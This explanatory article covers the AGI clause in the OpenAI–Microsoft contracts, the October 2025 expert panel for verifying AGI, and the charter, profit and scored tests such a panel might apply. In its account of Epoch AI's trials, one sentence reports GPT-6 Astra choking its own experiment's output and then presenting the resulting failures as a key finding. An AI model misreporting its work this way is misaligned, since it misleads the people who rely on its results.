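# The October 2025 OpenAI–Microsoft agreement and its expert panel for verifying AGI

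## What did the contracts say about AGI before October 2025?

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its largest outside investor, announced "a new definitive agreement" (OpenAI, 2025). Under it, a panel of independent experts would verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most human work. Verification would have ended some of Microsoft's rights and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. Six months later, on 27 April 2026, the companies amended the contract and, on most readings, stopped tying these rights and payments to AGI.

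The contracts first linked Microsoft's rights to AGI in 2019, years before the panel was created. Reporters came to call these provisions "the AGI clause". Most of what outsiders know about the early versions comes from journalists' anonymous sources and from the exhibits and testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. The case went to trial in the spring of 2026, with Microsoft as a co-defendant.

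### Why the license stopped at AGI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its articles of incorporation, an exhibit in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), gave its purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and said it was not organized for anyone's private gain. In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter, a short statement of principles, that defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

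Donations could not pay for the computers this would take. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified that by 2017 the founders had realized they would "need a big computer" and had begun to discuss for-profit structures. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. A draft term sheet from August 2018 warned investors to think of their money as close to a donation, since nobody could be sure what money would be for once AGI existed. It also put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

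Microsoft invested $1 billion in the subsidiary in July 2019, with an option on a second billion. In return it got exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial license to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI said in its announcement that building a product was the obvious way to pay for computing, but that doing so would have changed the organization's focus, so it would "license some of our pre-AGI technologies" instead. The term "pre-AGI" already excluded AGI itself from what OpenAI was selling to fund its research.

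Later press accounts also described the clause as a safeguard. The Decoder, a German AI news site, reported that it was meant to keep one profit-driven company from having sole control of a potentially world-changing technology. According to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, it was meant to stop Microsoft from misusing AGI. Both accounts fit the articles of incorporation, because a nonprofit that had promised AGI to all of humanity could hardly license it exclusively to one firm.

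Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision in 2019, The Information reported, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Microsoft also expected the real return to come from sales of Azure, its cloud service, as chief financial officer Amy Hood noted in a July 2019 email that GeekWire found among the court filings. Hood pointed out that the cap on investors' profits was larger than 90 percent of public companies, and she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

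Microsoft invested up to $2 billion more in March 2021, which the companies did not disclose until January 2023, and another $10 billion in January 2023. Together with the first investment, these came to about $13 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had explained the choice of partner to Musk in an October 2020 text message. He wrote that OpenAI could not compete with Google's DeepMind "without many billions of dollars" and that Microsoft was the source of money that required the least compromise.

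Microsoft's rights grew with each deal, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified about them in May 2026. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, reported that Microsoft received OpenAI's know-how, an "exclusive" license to commercialize its technology (OpenAI kept the right to do so too), and three streams of income: payments for Azure, a share of profits and a return on its equity. It could also place 20 of its own full-time employees inside OpenAI. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" because it could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own AI teams. By 2023, a clause that had looked like a formality could affect technology that Microsoft's own products relied on.

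### The definition of 2019 and who applied it

The 36-page 2019 contract became public in May 2026 as a trial exhibit. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*, The Verge's live blog of the trial (Lopatto and Field, 2026).

This is the charter's wording with one change, from "systems" to "a system". Read strictly, the contract set a harder test. A collection of specialized programs, one for legal drafting, another for radiology and so on, might satisfy the charter, while the contract required a single system that could do most of the work. The drafters may not have intended this difference and may have changed the wording only for grammatical reasons.

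Neither form of the definition lists occupations or gives a rule for weighing them, so "most" work could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages. Neither specifies whether physical labor counts, or whether the human standard is an average worker or an expert. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that an agreement that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs "something a little more concrete".

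Because the definition was so loose, much depended on OpenAI's board, which would apply it. Wired reported in 2025 that the board could declare AGI as the charter defined it and that Microsoft could contest the declaration only in court. Microsoft had no vote on the question and no seat on the board. According to the 2018 term sheet, the directors also owed their duties to the nonprofit, not to its investors.

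After a declaration of AGI, Microsoft could have kept using the models it already had but would have lost access to later ones, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Consistent with this, Nadella testified that under the early agreements Microsoft had no rights to OpenAI's technology after AGI and acquired them only in the 2025 restructuring.

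The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* seems to contradict Nadella's account. It repeats a claim by a source who spoke to The Information that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. Later reporting suggests that both accounts could be true if the license ran to 2030 and only a declaration of AGI could end it sooner. Where they do conflict, Nadella's account deserves more weight because he gave it under oath, about contracts his own company had negotiated.

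### Sufficient AGI and the $100 billion test

The 2023 investment introduced a second test, "sufficient AGI", based on a sum of money instead of a comparison with human workers. In December 2024, The Information reported, from documents OpenAI had distributed to investors, that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that "have the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The documents put those profits at about $100 billion.

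The sum came from the caps on investors' returns. Microsoft's part of it was $92 billion at the time of the 2023 deal, according to The Decoder's summary of a later article by The Information. The same figure came up at the trial, where Musk's lawyer questioned Nadella about a January 2023 memo in which Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, projected a $92 billion return on the company's $13 billion. A footnote added an increase of 20 percent a year from 2025, which would raise $92 billion to about $191 billion after four years of compounding. If the test followed the caps, as the wording in the investor documents implies, the threshold for sufficient AGI was due to rise every year that OpenAI failed to reach it.

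The condition in the investor documents was the *ability* to generate $100 billion in profits, and The Decoder later wrote that OpenAI did not have to earn the money first. Many reports instead described a requirement that OpenAI *earn* that sum. heise online, for example, wrote that a model would count as AGI once it generated at least $100 billion in profit, and noted that OpenAI was on course to lose about $5 billion in 2024. OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so a test of past earnings would have put off any finding of AGI for many years. A loss-making company could in principle pass a test of capacity if it had a strong enough model and a persuasive forecast.

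It also meant that Microsoft could lose access to new models on the basis of profits it had not yet received. That may be why Microsoft had a say in the second test but not in the first. Wired reported that Microsoft had to approve a finding of sufficient AGI but could not unreasonably dispute it. The Decoder reported that the board made the finding and that Microsoft had to approve only the method of reaching it. The two accounts may differ little in practice, since a profit forecast of this kind consists almost entirely of its method, meaning the assumptions about prices, customers, costs and competitors.

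Reporters disagreed about how the two tests fitted together.

| Account | Relation between the two tests |
|---|---|
| The Decoder, on the investor documents | Both at once: a system had to outperform humans at most valuable work and also meet the profit figure |
| TechRepublic | Either one: a declaration by the board or the profit threshold could cost Microsoft its access to later models |
| Wired | Two separate determinations, with a different role for Microsoft in each |

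If both conditions had to hold, Microsoft could hold up the whole clause by withholding its approval of the second. If either was enough, the board could declare AGI under the charter's definition without meeting the profit test, and Microsoft's only recourse was a lawsuit. Microsoft tried to get rid of the clause altogether in 2025, which suggests that it took the second possibility seriously.

### The negotiations of 2025

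OpenAI reopened the contract because it wanted a new corporate structure. On 27 December 2024 it announced that it would end its capped-profit arrangement. The original plan would have removed the nonprofit and left an ordinary venture-backed company, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware objected. The compromise was a recapitalization in which the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a social purpose alongside profit. It would have ordinary shares and no cap on returns, and the nonprofit would keep control of it.

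The change also needed Microsoft's consent, under terms dating from its first $1 billion investment. An internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court filings, listed "Major Decisions" that required investors' approval: changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Approval required a majority of the limited partners, weighted by how much money each had put in. Microsoft had put in 85 percent, so no majority was possible without it. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who worked on the deal, confirmed in a deposition that these rights covered the recapitalization. He also insisted that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" on OpenAI's board, which was true but did not affect its approval rights as an investor.

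OpenAI had more reason than Microsoft to finish the talks quickly. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had agreed to put $40 billion into OpenAI, but half of that depended on OpenAI completing its recapitalization by the end of 2025. OpenAI was also preparing for a possible stock market listing and wanted to reduce the 20 percent of its revenue that it paid to Microsoft. If the talks failed, Microsoft would keep its existing rights to revenue and profits, and The Decoder reported that Microsoft was threatening to let the talks stall.

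In exchange, Microsoft wanted the AGI clause removed and rights to OpenAI's technology beyond 2030, according to The Information. OpenAI refused to drop the clause. It had obvious reasons to keep it, since its board could end Microsoft's access to future models by declaring AGI, and the same contract barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own. OpenAI was also rumored to be considering legal action against Microsoft for anti-competitive behavior.

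The two chief executives also disagreed about how near AGI was, and each man's opinion matched his company's interest. Altman suggested that it was close. Nadella dismissed this as hype and "benchmark-hacking", and proposed 10 percent annual growth in the world economy as his own test. No AI laboratory could meet that standard just by releasing a model, however good. One compromise under discussion would have replaced AGI in the contract with "artificial superintelligence", a more distant threshold. This would have extended Microsoft's access while letting OpenAI keep some kind of clause.

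Wired reported in 2025 that an unpublished OpenAI paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", which sorted AI systems into stages of ability, could complicate the talks with Microsoft. As long as the only standard was a single sentence in the charter, the board had wide discretion over when to declare AGI. If the paper had been published, Microsoft's lawyers could have compared a declaration with OpenAI's own scale.

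The recapitalization also affected the clause because it was to abolish the caps on investors' returns, from which the 2023 profit test took its figure. Without the caps, there would be no "maximum total profits" to measure a system against, so the companies would have had to rewrite that part of the contract even if they had agreed about everything else.

OpenAI and Microsoft also had to settle how much of the new company Microsoft would own in place of its claim on capped profits. The valuation mattered because a claim worth a given amount is a larger share of a less valuable company. Morgan Stanley, which advised Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion. Goldman Sachs, which advised OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion.

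On 11 September 2025 the companies signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding that outlined a deal and gave them 45 days to agree the final terms. It set Microsoft's stake at 32.5 percent, which the SoftBank round later diluted to 27 percent. The 45 days ran out on 26 October, and the transaction closed on 28 October.

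## What did the October 2025 agreement change?

Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI's board could no longer end Microsoft's access to later models by declaring AGI. Microsoft kept its license to OpenAI's models through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived. AGI could still end Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to confidential research, and the payments it received from OpenAI. A declaration by OpenAI could end the payments and the research access only if an expert panel verified it.

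The companies did not publish the contract, so outsiders know its terms from the joint announcement of 28 October and from remarks Nadella and Altman made over the next few days. The announcement gave no end date for the revenue share or for Microsoft's exclusive rights. These rights included Azure's position as the only outside cloud service to offer OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Nadella said on an earnings call on 29 October that the payments and the exclusive rights would continue "until AGI or through 2030", according to the transcript published by Microsoft (2025).

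| Right or payment | AGI event that would have ended it | Latest end date |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products, including post-AGI models | None | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's rights to model weights, architecture and code | None | Not stated, probably through 2032 |
| Microsoft's rights to research IP | Verification | Through 2030 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's license | "AGI", with no mention of declaration or verification | Through 2030, according to Nadella |
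| Azure's API exclusivity | "AGI", with no mention of declaration or verification | Through 2030, according to Nadella |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments | Verification | Through 2030, according to Nadella |
| Compute thresholds for AGI models that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's IP | Declaration | Not stated |
| Microsoft's stake of about 27 percent | None | None |
| OpenAI's purchase of $250 billion of Azure services | None stated | Not stated |
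| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware | None; the agreement itself excluded them | October 2025 |

### Models, weights and research

In *OpenAI Gets Their Cake and Microsoft Gets Their Stake*, the technology commentator Siegler described the license through 2032 as a two-year extension and "a big win for Microsoft". The license covered post-AGI models "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase the companies did not explain. The guardrails could have been a formality or a way for OpenAI to restrict what Microsoft did with the most capable models, depending on who set them.

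Microsoft would have kept its rights to the models' weights after AGI was verified. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. The agreement set an earlier limit for research IP, the confidential methods that Microsoft could use only until verification or through 2030. OpenAI and Microsoft wrote that research IP "does not include" model architecture, model weights, the code for running and fine-tuning models, or IP related to data center hardware and software, and that Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights". People often think that Microsoft would have lost the weights, because a quick reader can mistake this list for things that Microsoft could not have.

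Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, reached the same conclusion about the models that OpenAI sells, but wrote that Microsoft would not get the weights or the main details of the architecture for models "considered 'research'". The announcement is less clear. It counts "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as research IP, to which Microsoft had rights until verification, and rights to a model would be of little use without its weights. But it also excludes weights from research IP without distinguishing between released and internal models.

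The inclusion of internal models was important because an AI company can keep its best model in-house, use it to write code, run experiments or help train the next one, and release a weaker version later or nothing at all. If Microsoft's rights had covered only products, OpenAI could have withheld its strongest systems by not releasing them. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, an article in The Verge, pointed out that Microsoft could also use this research to try to reach AGI before OpenAI.

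Verification would have ended this access when it was most valuable. OpenAI could then have kept an AGI system in-house, and Microsoft would probably have had no claim to it until OpenAI turned it into a product. Microsoft's position is uncertain because the license also covered "models post-AGI", which could mean every later model or only those OpenAI released.

Microsoft's contractual right to OpenAI's research did not guarantee that its staff would learn what they wanted to know. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* describes an earlier dispute over the same kind of access. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI unit, had tried to replicate OpenAI's models. He complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its obligations, and took the complaint to Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer. Because OpenAI shared information selectively,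 Microsoft's teams had trouble understanding techniques such as "chain of thought" reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps before it answers.

### "Until AGI", "declared" and "verifies"

The announcement describes the arrival of AGI in three different ways, and the differences affect who could have changed the two companies' rights.

Microsoft's exclusive license and Azure's API exclusivity were to last "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)". This wording does not specify whether the exclusivity would end when OpenAI declared AGI or when the panel verified it. If a declaration was enough, OpenAI could have offered its API through Amazon or Google without waiting for the panel to agree.

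The companies wrote that the compute thresholds would apply "prior to AGI being declared". Read literally, this means that a declaration by OpenAI would have lifted a restriction on Microsoft even if the panel later rejected it. That would be odd, and the announcement's drafters may have used "declared" loosely to cover both declaration and verification. But if the contract had the same wording, OpenAI would have had a reason not to make a declaration that it expected the panel to reject.

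The revenue share and the research rights depended on when "the expert panel verifies AGI". The companies did not explain whether payments would stop on the day of the panel's finding or from the earlier date of the declaration. Because revenue was large and growing, the difference could have been worth billions of dollars if the review took several months.

Altman's account of API exclusivity differed from the announcement. He and Nadella discussed the deal with the investor Brad Gerstner in BG2's *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella. A Halloween Special*, a podcast episode recorded the day after the earnings call. Gerstner suggested that OpenAI could not offer its leading models on other big clouds until 2032 or verification, whichever came first. Altman corrected him, saying that OpenAI would keep "stateless APIs on Azure exclusively through 2030" and distribute everything else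 elsewhere.

The date matches Nadella's. The word "stateless" makes the exclusivity narrower than the announcement suggests. A stateless API handles each request without any memory of earlier ones, so the exclusivity might not have covered software that remembers a customer's work between sessions. Altman also left out the exception for AGI, but he was probably being brief. Later in the conversation, Gerstner said that both exclusivity and the revenue share would end early if the panel verified AGI, and neither chief executive disagreed. This is weak evidence that "until AGI" meant until verification, because Gerstner was an interviewer summarizing the contract.

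### Payments, shares and Azure

The October announcement does not give the percentage of revenue that OpenAI paid Microsoft, and TechBriefly's *OpenAI commitment drives Microsoft’s future contracts to record $625 billion* (2026) noted that neither company had publicly confirmed the reported 20 percent. Until April 2026, Microsoft must also have been paying OpenAI a revenue share, because it wrote in that month's terms, which the business newsletter Stratechery reproduced, that it "will no longer pay a revenue share to OpenAI". The October announcement does not mention these payments, and their size is unknown.

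OpenAI did get some relief on timing, because "payments will be made over a longer period of time". Siegler took this to mean that OpenAI would pay less at first, as it had wanted. The companies did not explain how the longer schedule fitted with an end in 2030, or whether OpenAI would still owe postponed payments after verification. On BG2, Gerstner described the revenue share as running to 2032, and Nadella replied that it would last until AGI or "the end of the term". Nadella had been more precise the day before, when he gave investors the date of 2030.

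Microsoft's stake in OpenAI did not depend on AGI. The stake of about 27 percent was worth roughly $135 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for OpenAI. According to Siegler, it replaced a right to 75 percent of OpenAI's profits until Microsoft had recovered its investment and 49 percent after that. Microsoft's filing for the last quarter of 2025 reported that it had paid $11.7 billion of its $13 billion commitment by the end of December. It also recorded $10 billion of net gains on OpenAI for the quarter, mostly from the recapitalization. As om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026) explained, Microsoft's percentage had fallen, but OpenAI's implied value had risen faster.

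OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Hood told analysts on the October call that Microsoft's backlog of signed business was $392 billion before this purchase. TechBriefly reported that it had reached $625 billion three months later. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, under which OpenAI had to offer it new computing contracts before going to anyone else. The technology analyst Zeus Kerravala told Nolan that this was a "major concession", but that Microsoft had been struggling to supply enough computing anyway and got long-term access to OpenAI's technology.

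Several smaller terms also gave OpenAI more independence:

- Microsoft no longer had rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware. Siegler connected this with the device that OpenAI was developing with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief.
- OpenAI could develop products with other companies and run them on any cloud, unless they were API products, which had to stay on Azure.
- It could sell API access to US national security agencies through any cloud.
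- It could release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met capability criteria that the companies did not publish.

### Microsoft's freedom to build AGI

The earlier contract's ban on Microsoft developing its own AGI was to last until 2030, according to sources who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, as reported by The Decoder. *OpenAI used to prevent Microsoft pursuing AGI* repeats the same date, which a source gave Business Insider. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that the contract also capped the computation Microsoft could use to train a model. Suleyman told them that "for a company of our scale, that's a big limitation". The cap would have held Microsoft back even if it had never described its work as AGI research, because more capable models generally take more computation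 to train.

From October 2025, Microsoft could pursue AGI "alone or in partnership with third parties". One possible partner was Anthropic, an OpenAI rival whose Claude models Microsoft already offered in its office software. The new compute thresholds applied only if Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to develop AGI, so they would not have applied to a model built entirely from Microsoft's own research.

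The companies did not disclose the thresholds, writing only that they were "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today". Siegler and The Verge read them as limits on how much computation Microsoft could use. If the companies fixed the limits in October 2025, the limits would have become more restrictive each year as developers trained larger models. They may also have been hard to enforce, because Microsoft's engineers had years of access to OpenAI's methods and the announcement does not explain how anyone would establish that Microsoft had built a new model without them.

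On 6 November 2025, nine days after the deal, Suleyman announced Microsoft's own effort, the MAI Superintelligence Team. He would lead it, with Karén Simonyan as chief scientist. "Superintelligence" usually means AI well beyond human ability, and Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) described the team's goals as more ambitious than AGI. Suleyman called his version "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced AI that always serves people.

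In Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, he estimated that the team would need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models, and he told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft would need several years to become fully self-sufficient. Until then Microsoft would still depend on OpenAI's models, so its license through 2032 was more valuable to it than the freedom to compete.

### An example: OpenAI declares AGI in mid-2027

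If the agreement had stayed in force and OpenAI had declared AGI in mid-2027, the results would have depended on whether the expert panel verified the declaration.

| | (a) The panel agrees | (b) The panel refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft keeps | Its license to models and products through 2032, including weights; its shares; OpenAI's Azure purchases; its freedom to build AGI | All of these, plus research IP and the revenue share through 2030 |
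| Microsoft loses | Research IP, the revenue share and its exclusive rights, each about three and a half years early | Nothing for certain, but its exclusive rights if a declaration alone counted as "AGI" |
| OpenAI keeps | The money it would have paid Microsoft; sole control of its research methods; the choice of which clouds offer its API | Its other rights under the agreement, such as developing products with third parties |
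| OpenAI loses | The compute thresholds that restricted Microsoft | The savings it had hoped for, and perhaps the compute thresholds as well |

The revenue share is the easiest part to quantify. Assuming annual revenue of $50 billion, OpenAI would owe Microsoft about $10 billion a year at the reported rate of 20 percent. The $50 billion is an illustration, not a forecast. If revenue stayed at that level from mid-2027 to the end of 2030, the panel's decision would be worth about $35 billion. These figures leave out Microsoft's payments to OpenAI and the longer payment schedule. For comparison, om.co put OpenAI's annualized revenue at roughly $25 billion in the spring of 2026, which would make the share about $5 billion a year.

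Microsoft would have recovered part of its loss as a shareholder. If OpenAI kept an extra $10 billion a year, Microsoft's 27 percent share would be $2.7 billion before tax. The rest would benefit OpenAI's other owners, including the nonprofit that controls the company, the OpenAI Foundation, whose 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion. OpenAI and most of its owners therefore had a financial interest in an early declaration, while Microsoft had an interest in a late one or none.

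The panel could verify AGI only after OpenAI declared it. Without a declaration, Microsoft's rights would have run to their final dates. Nadella seemed comfortable with this arrangement. He told analysts that he did not expect anyone to achieve AGI, as the contract defined it, "anytime soon". Nolan considered the panel a win for Microsoft, which had reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely based on one high-performing model.

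A finding of AGI would also have been worth less the later it came. If Nadella's dates are right, the revenue share, the exclusive rights and the research rights were all due to expire at the end of 2030 anyway. A finding in 2027 would have saved OpenAI several years of payments, compared with a few weeks' worth in December 2030.

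## Who would have sat on the panel, and what test would it have applied?

The October 2025 announcement described an independent expert panel whose one task was to verify a declaration of AGI after OpenAI had made one. OpenAI and Microsoft did not name the members or say who would choose them, and OpenAI declined to give The Verge further details, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. The companies also did not disclose the panel's criteria or say what AGI meant, as The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out.

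### The rules the companies did not publish

Companies often agree in advance to let an outside specialist settle a technical question between them, a procedure called expert determination. When one company buys another, for example, the contract may name an accounting firm to set the final price if the sides disagree about the accounts. The expert's answer usually binds both sides. Courts tend to overturn it only on narrow grounds, such as fraud, an obvious error, or an expert who answered a different question from the one in the contract.

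Arbitration is more formal than expert determination, and arbitration laws supply much of the procedure that a contract leaves out. An expert's powers come mainly from the contract, so a gap in it can cause more trouble. The companies did not disclose which procedure they chose, but expert determination is the closest ordinary model for a panel that answers one technical question.

| Undisclosed rule | Common practice in expert determination | How it could have decided the outcome |
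|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members | The two sides agree, or an outside body chooses if they cannot | If each company chose half the members, a neutral chair could have had the deciding vote. Without an outside body, either company could have stalled by rejecting every candidate |
| Number of members | One expert, or an odd number | An even-numbered panel could have tied, leaving the declaration unverified |
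| Conflicts of interest | Experts disclose their ties to both sides | A strict rule would have excluded many people who know large models well, because they have worked for AI companies or own shares in them |
| Access to models | Each side supplies what the expert asks for | A panel that saw only OpenAI's own results would have relied on OpenAI's choice of tests |
| Standard of proof | Contracts often leave it out; civil courts usually ask what is more likely than not | Experts who thought it 60 percent likely that a system was AGI would have approved it by the civil standard and refused it by a stricter one |
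| Deadline | Often a few weeks | If OpenAI owed $10 billion a year, a six-month review could have cost it $5 billion |
| Voting rule | A majority, unless the contract requires more | One dissenter could have blocked a finding that needed unanimity |
| Appeal | None, except on narrow grounds | With a full right of appeal, Microsoft could have kept the question open for years |

The voting rule alone could have greatly changed the odds of the panel verifying AGI. Suppose each of five experts has a 60 percent chance of agreeing with OpenAI, independently of the others. A panel that decided by majority would then verify AGI about 68 percent of the time, and one that had to be unanimous only about 8 percent of the time. Real experts would look at the same evidence and influence one another, so the difference would be smaller, but a unanimity requirement would still favor Microsoft.

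It was also unclear what counted as declaring AGI. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra, released that day, met the definition. The companies had amended the contract by then, but under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft might have argued that such a remark lifted the compute thresholds, which applied only until AGI was "declared". OpenAI could have answered that he was giving a personal opinion.

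### Which definition was in the contract?

These procedures would have mattered less if the contract had given the panel a precise test. OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, which implies the contract contained one, but they did not publish it. It could have been the 2019 wording, the 2023 profit test, a combination of the two, or a new definition from October 2025.

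The definition of AGI also affects who would have been qualified to serve, because "expert" covers several professions. Labor economists could judge whether a system outperforms people at most valuable work, and accountants and financial analysts could assess a forecast of $100 billion in profits. A test of human-like mental abilities would require psychologists.

### The charter definition, word by word

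OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By late 2026 the best models had a good claim to being "highly autonomous". OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. ORGWorld, a benchmark of simulated nine-hour workdays, tests whether a model can handle changing duties and follow an organization's rules without constant direction. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of these days, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20 percent, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). An employee who failed on three days in ten would soon lose the job, but the charter requires autonomy, which a system can have without being reliable.

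"Outperform humans" is harder to satisfy. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, gave leading models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22 percent of runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

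Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of them met the employee standard, including the two models at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center, so on that task the answer depends on whether "humans" means Epoch's staff or the people it might hire.

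Epoch is a small research organization, and its tasks cannot represent the whole economy. Its average also leaves out a basic charting task, which Epoch removed because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. If evaluators keep removing the tasks that models master, the average will understate how much of the work models can do.

A small change of wording would make the test easier. In Fortune, Nolan paraphrased OpenAI's definition as a system that performs most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks "as well or better than a human". This version excludes physical labor and requires only that the system match humans. The charter requires it to outperform them and doesn't exclude physical labor, so a model that beat people at every desk job might still fall short of "most" work.

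The panel would also have needed a way to weigh one kind of work against another. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis built 206 tasks for the GDPx benchmark with 14 specialized data suppliers. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that tests should cover the fields where frontier models will have the most impact, and criticize benchmarks that select fields by their share of the economy. GDPx includes chip design and quantitative trading but leaves out government and real estate. This approach makes sense for tracking frontier models, but a panel that used it to decide what "most" work meant would ignore the jobs of millions of people.

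Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher at the University of Sydney, objects to the phrase "economically valuable". She told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that value depends on wages, regulation, institutions and what societies choose to reward. An unchanged system could therefore move closer to or further from qualifying as AGI because pay had changed in some occupation.

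On a strict reading, no model met the charter's definition in late 2026. Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Fable 5.2, used a much easier test in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026): whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He acknowledged that this leaves out most actual jobs. Even so, he concluded that the model was only "almost" AGI because its abilities were still uneven.

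### The profit test

OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so it would clearly fail the profit test if it had to earn the $100 billion first.

If a system only has to be capable of earning $100 billion in profit, the panel would have to judge a forecast, and the reported wording includes no time period for one. A system that could earn $5 billion a year would reach $100 billion in 20 years but not in ten. The panel would also have to decide whether to subtract the cost of training the system, and estimate how long customers would pay for it before a competitor released something better.

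OpenAI could have used its own valuation as evidence. Information Age put the valuation at more than $852 billion in September 2026, and investors who pay such a price presumably expect lifetime profits far above $100 billion. But they are also paying for models that OpenAI has not built yet, so the valuation is weak evidence about any existing system, and a panel could reasonably have decided either way.

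### A scored definition

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), published about two weeks before the October agreement, offers the most detailed alternative. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones.

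The paper adapts tests of these abilities for AI and weights ten areas at 10 percent each. A total score of 100 percent means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent.

| Area (maximum 10 percent) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
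| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn from recent experience and remember it later. A model with that gap could score at most 90 percent overall. The total also depends on how the ten scores are combined, and a panel that multiplied them instead of adding them would give GPT-5 a zero.

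The website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores for the same two models, which are well behind those of late 2026, so the panel would have had to test a new model itself. They say that anyone can do this by hand, since their definition is a list of tasks and not a fixed dataset. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, points out that the definition does not state whether a system passes if it performs well only when someone prompts it. The panel would have had to settle this before testing.

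This test also measures something different from the charter's. Hendrycks and colleagues write that their score doesn't cover physical skills or specialized economic know-how, and doesn't directly predict automation. A model with a perfect score might still lack the professional knowledge to replace an engineer. A company could also earn enormous profits from a model that forgets every conversation.

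| Test | Probable finding in late 2026 | What could change the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Charter definition | Not AGI | Counting only computer work, accepting performance equal to a human's, or comparing models with average workers |
| Profit test, money already earned | Not AGI | Only years of large profits |
| Profit test, ability to earn | Uncertain | The forecast period, the treatment of costs and the weight given to OpenAI's valuation |
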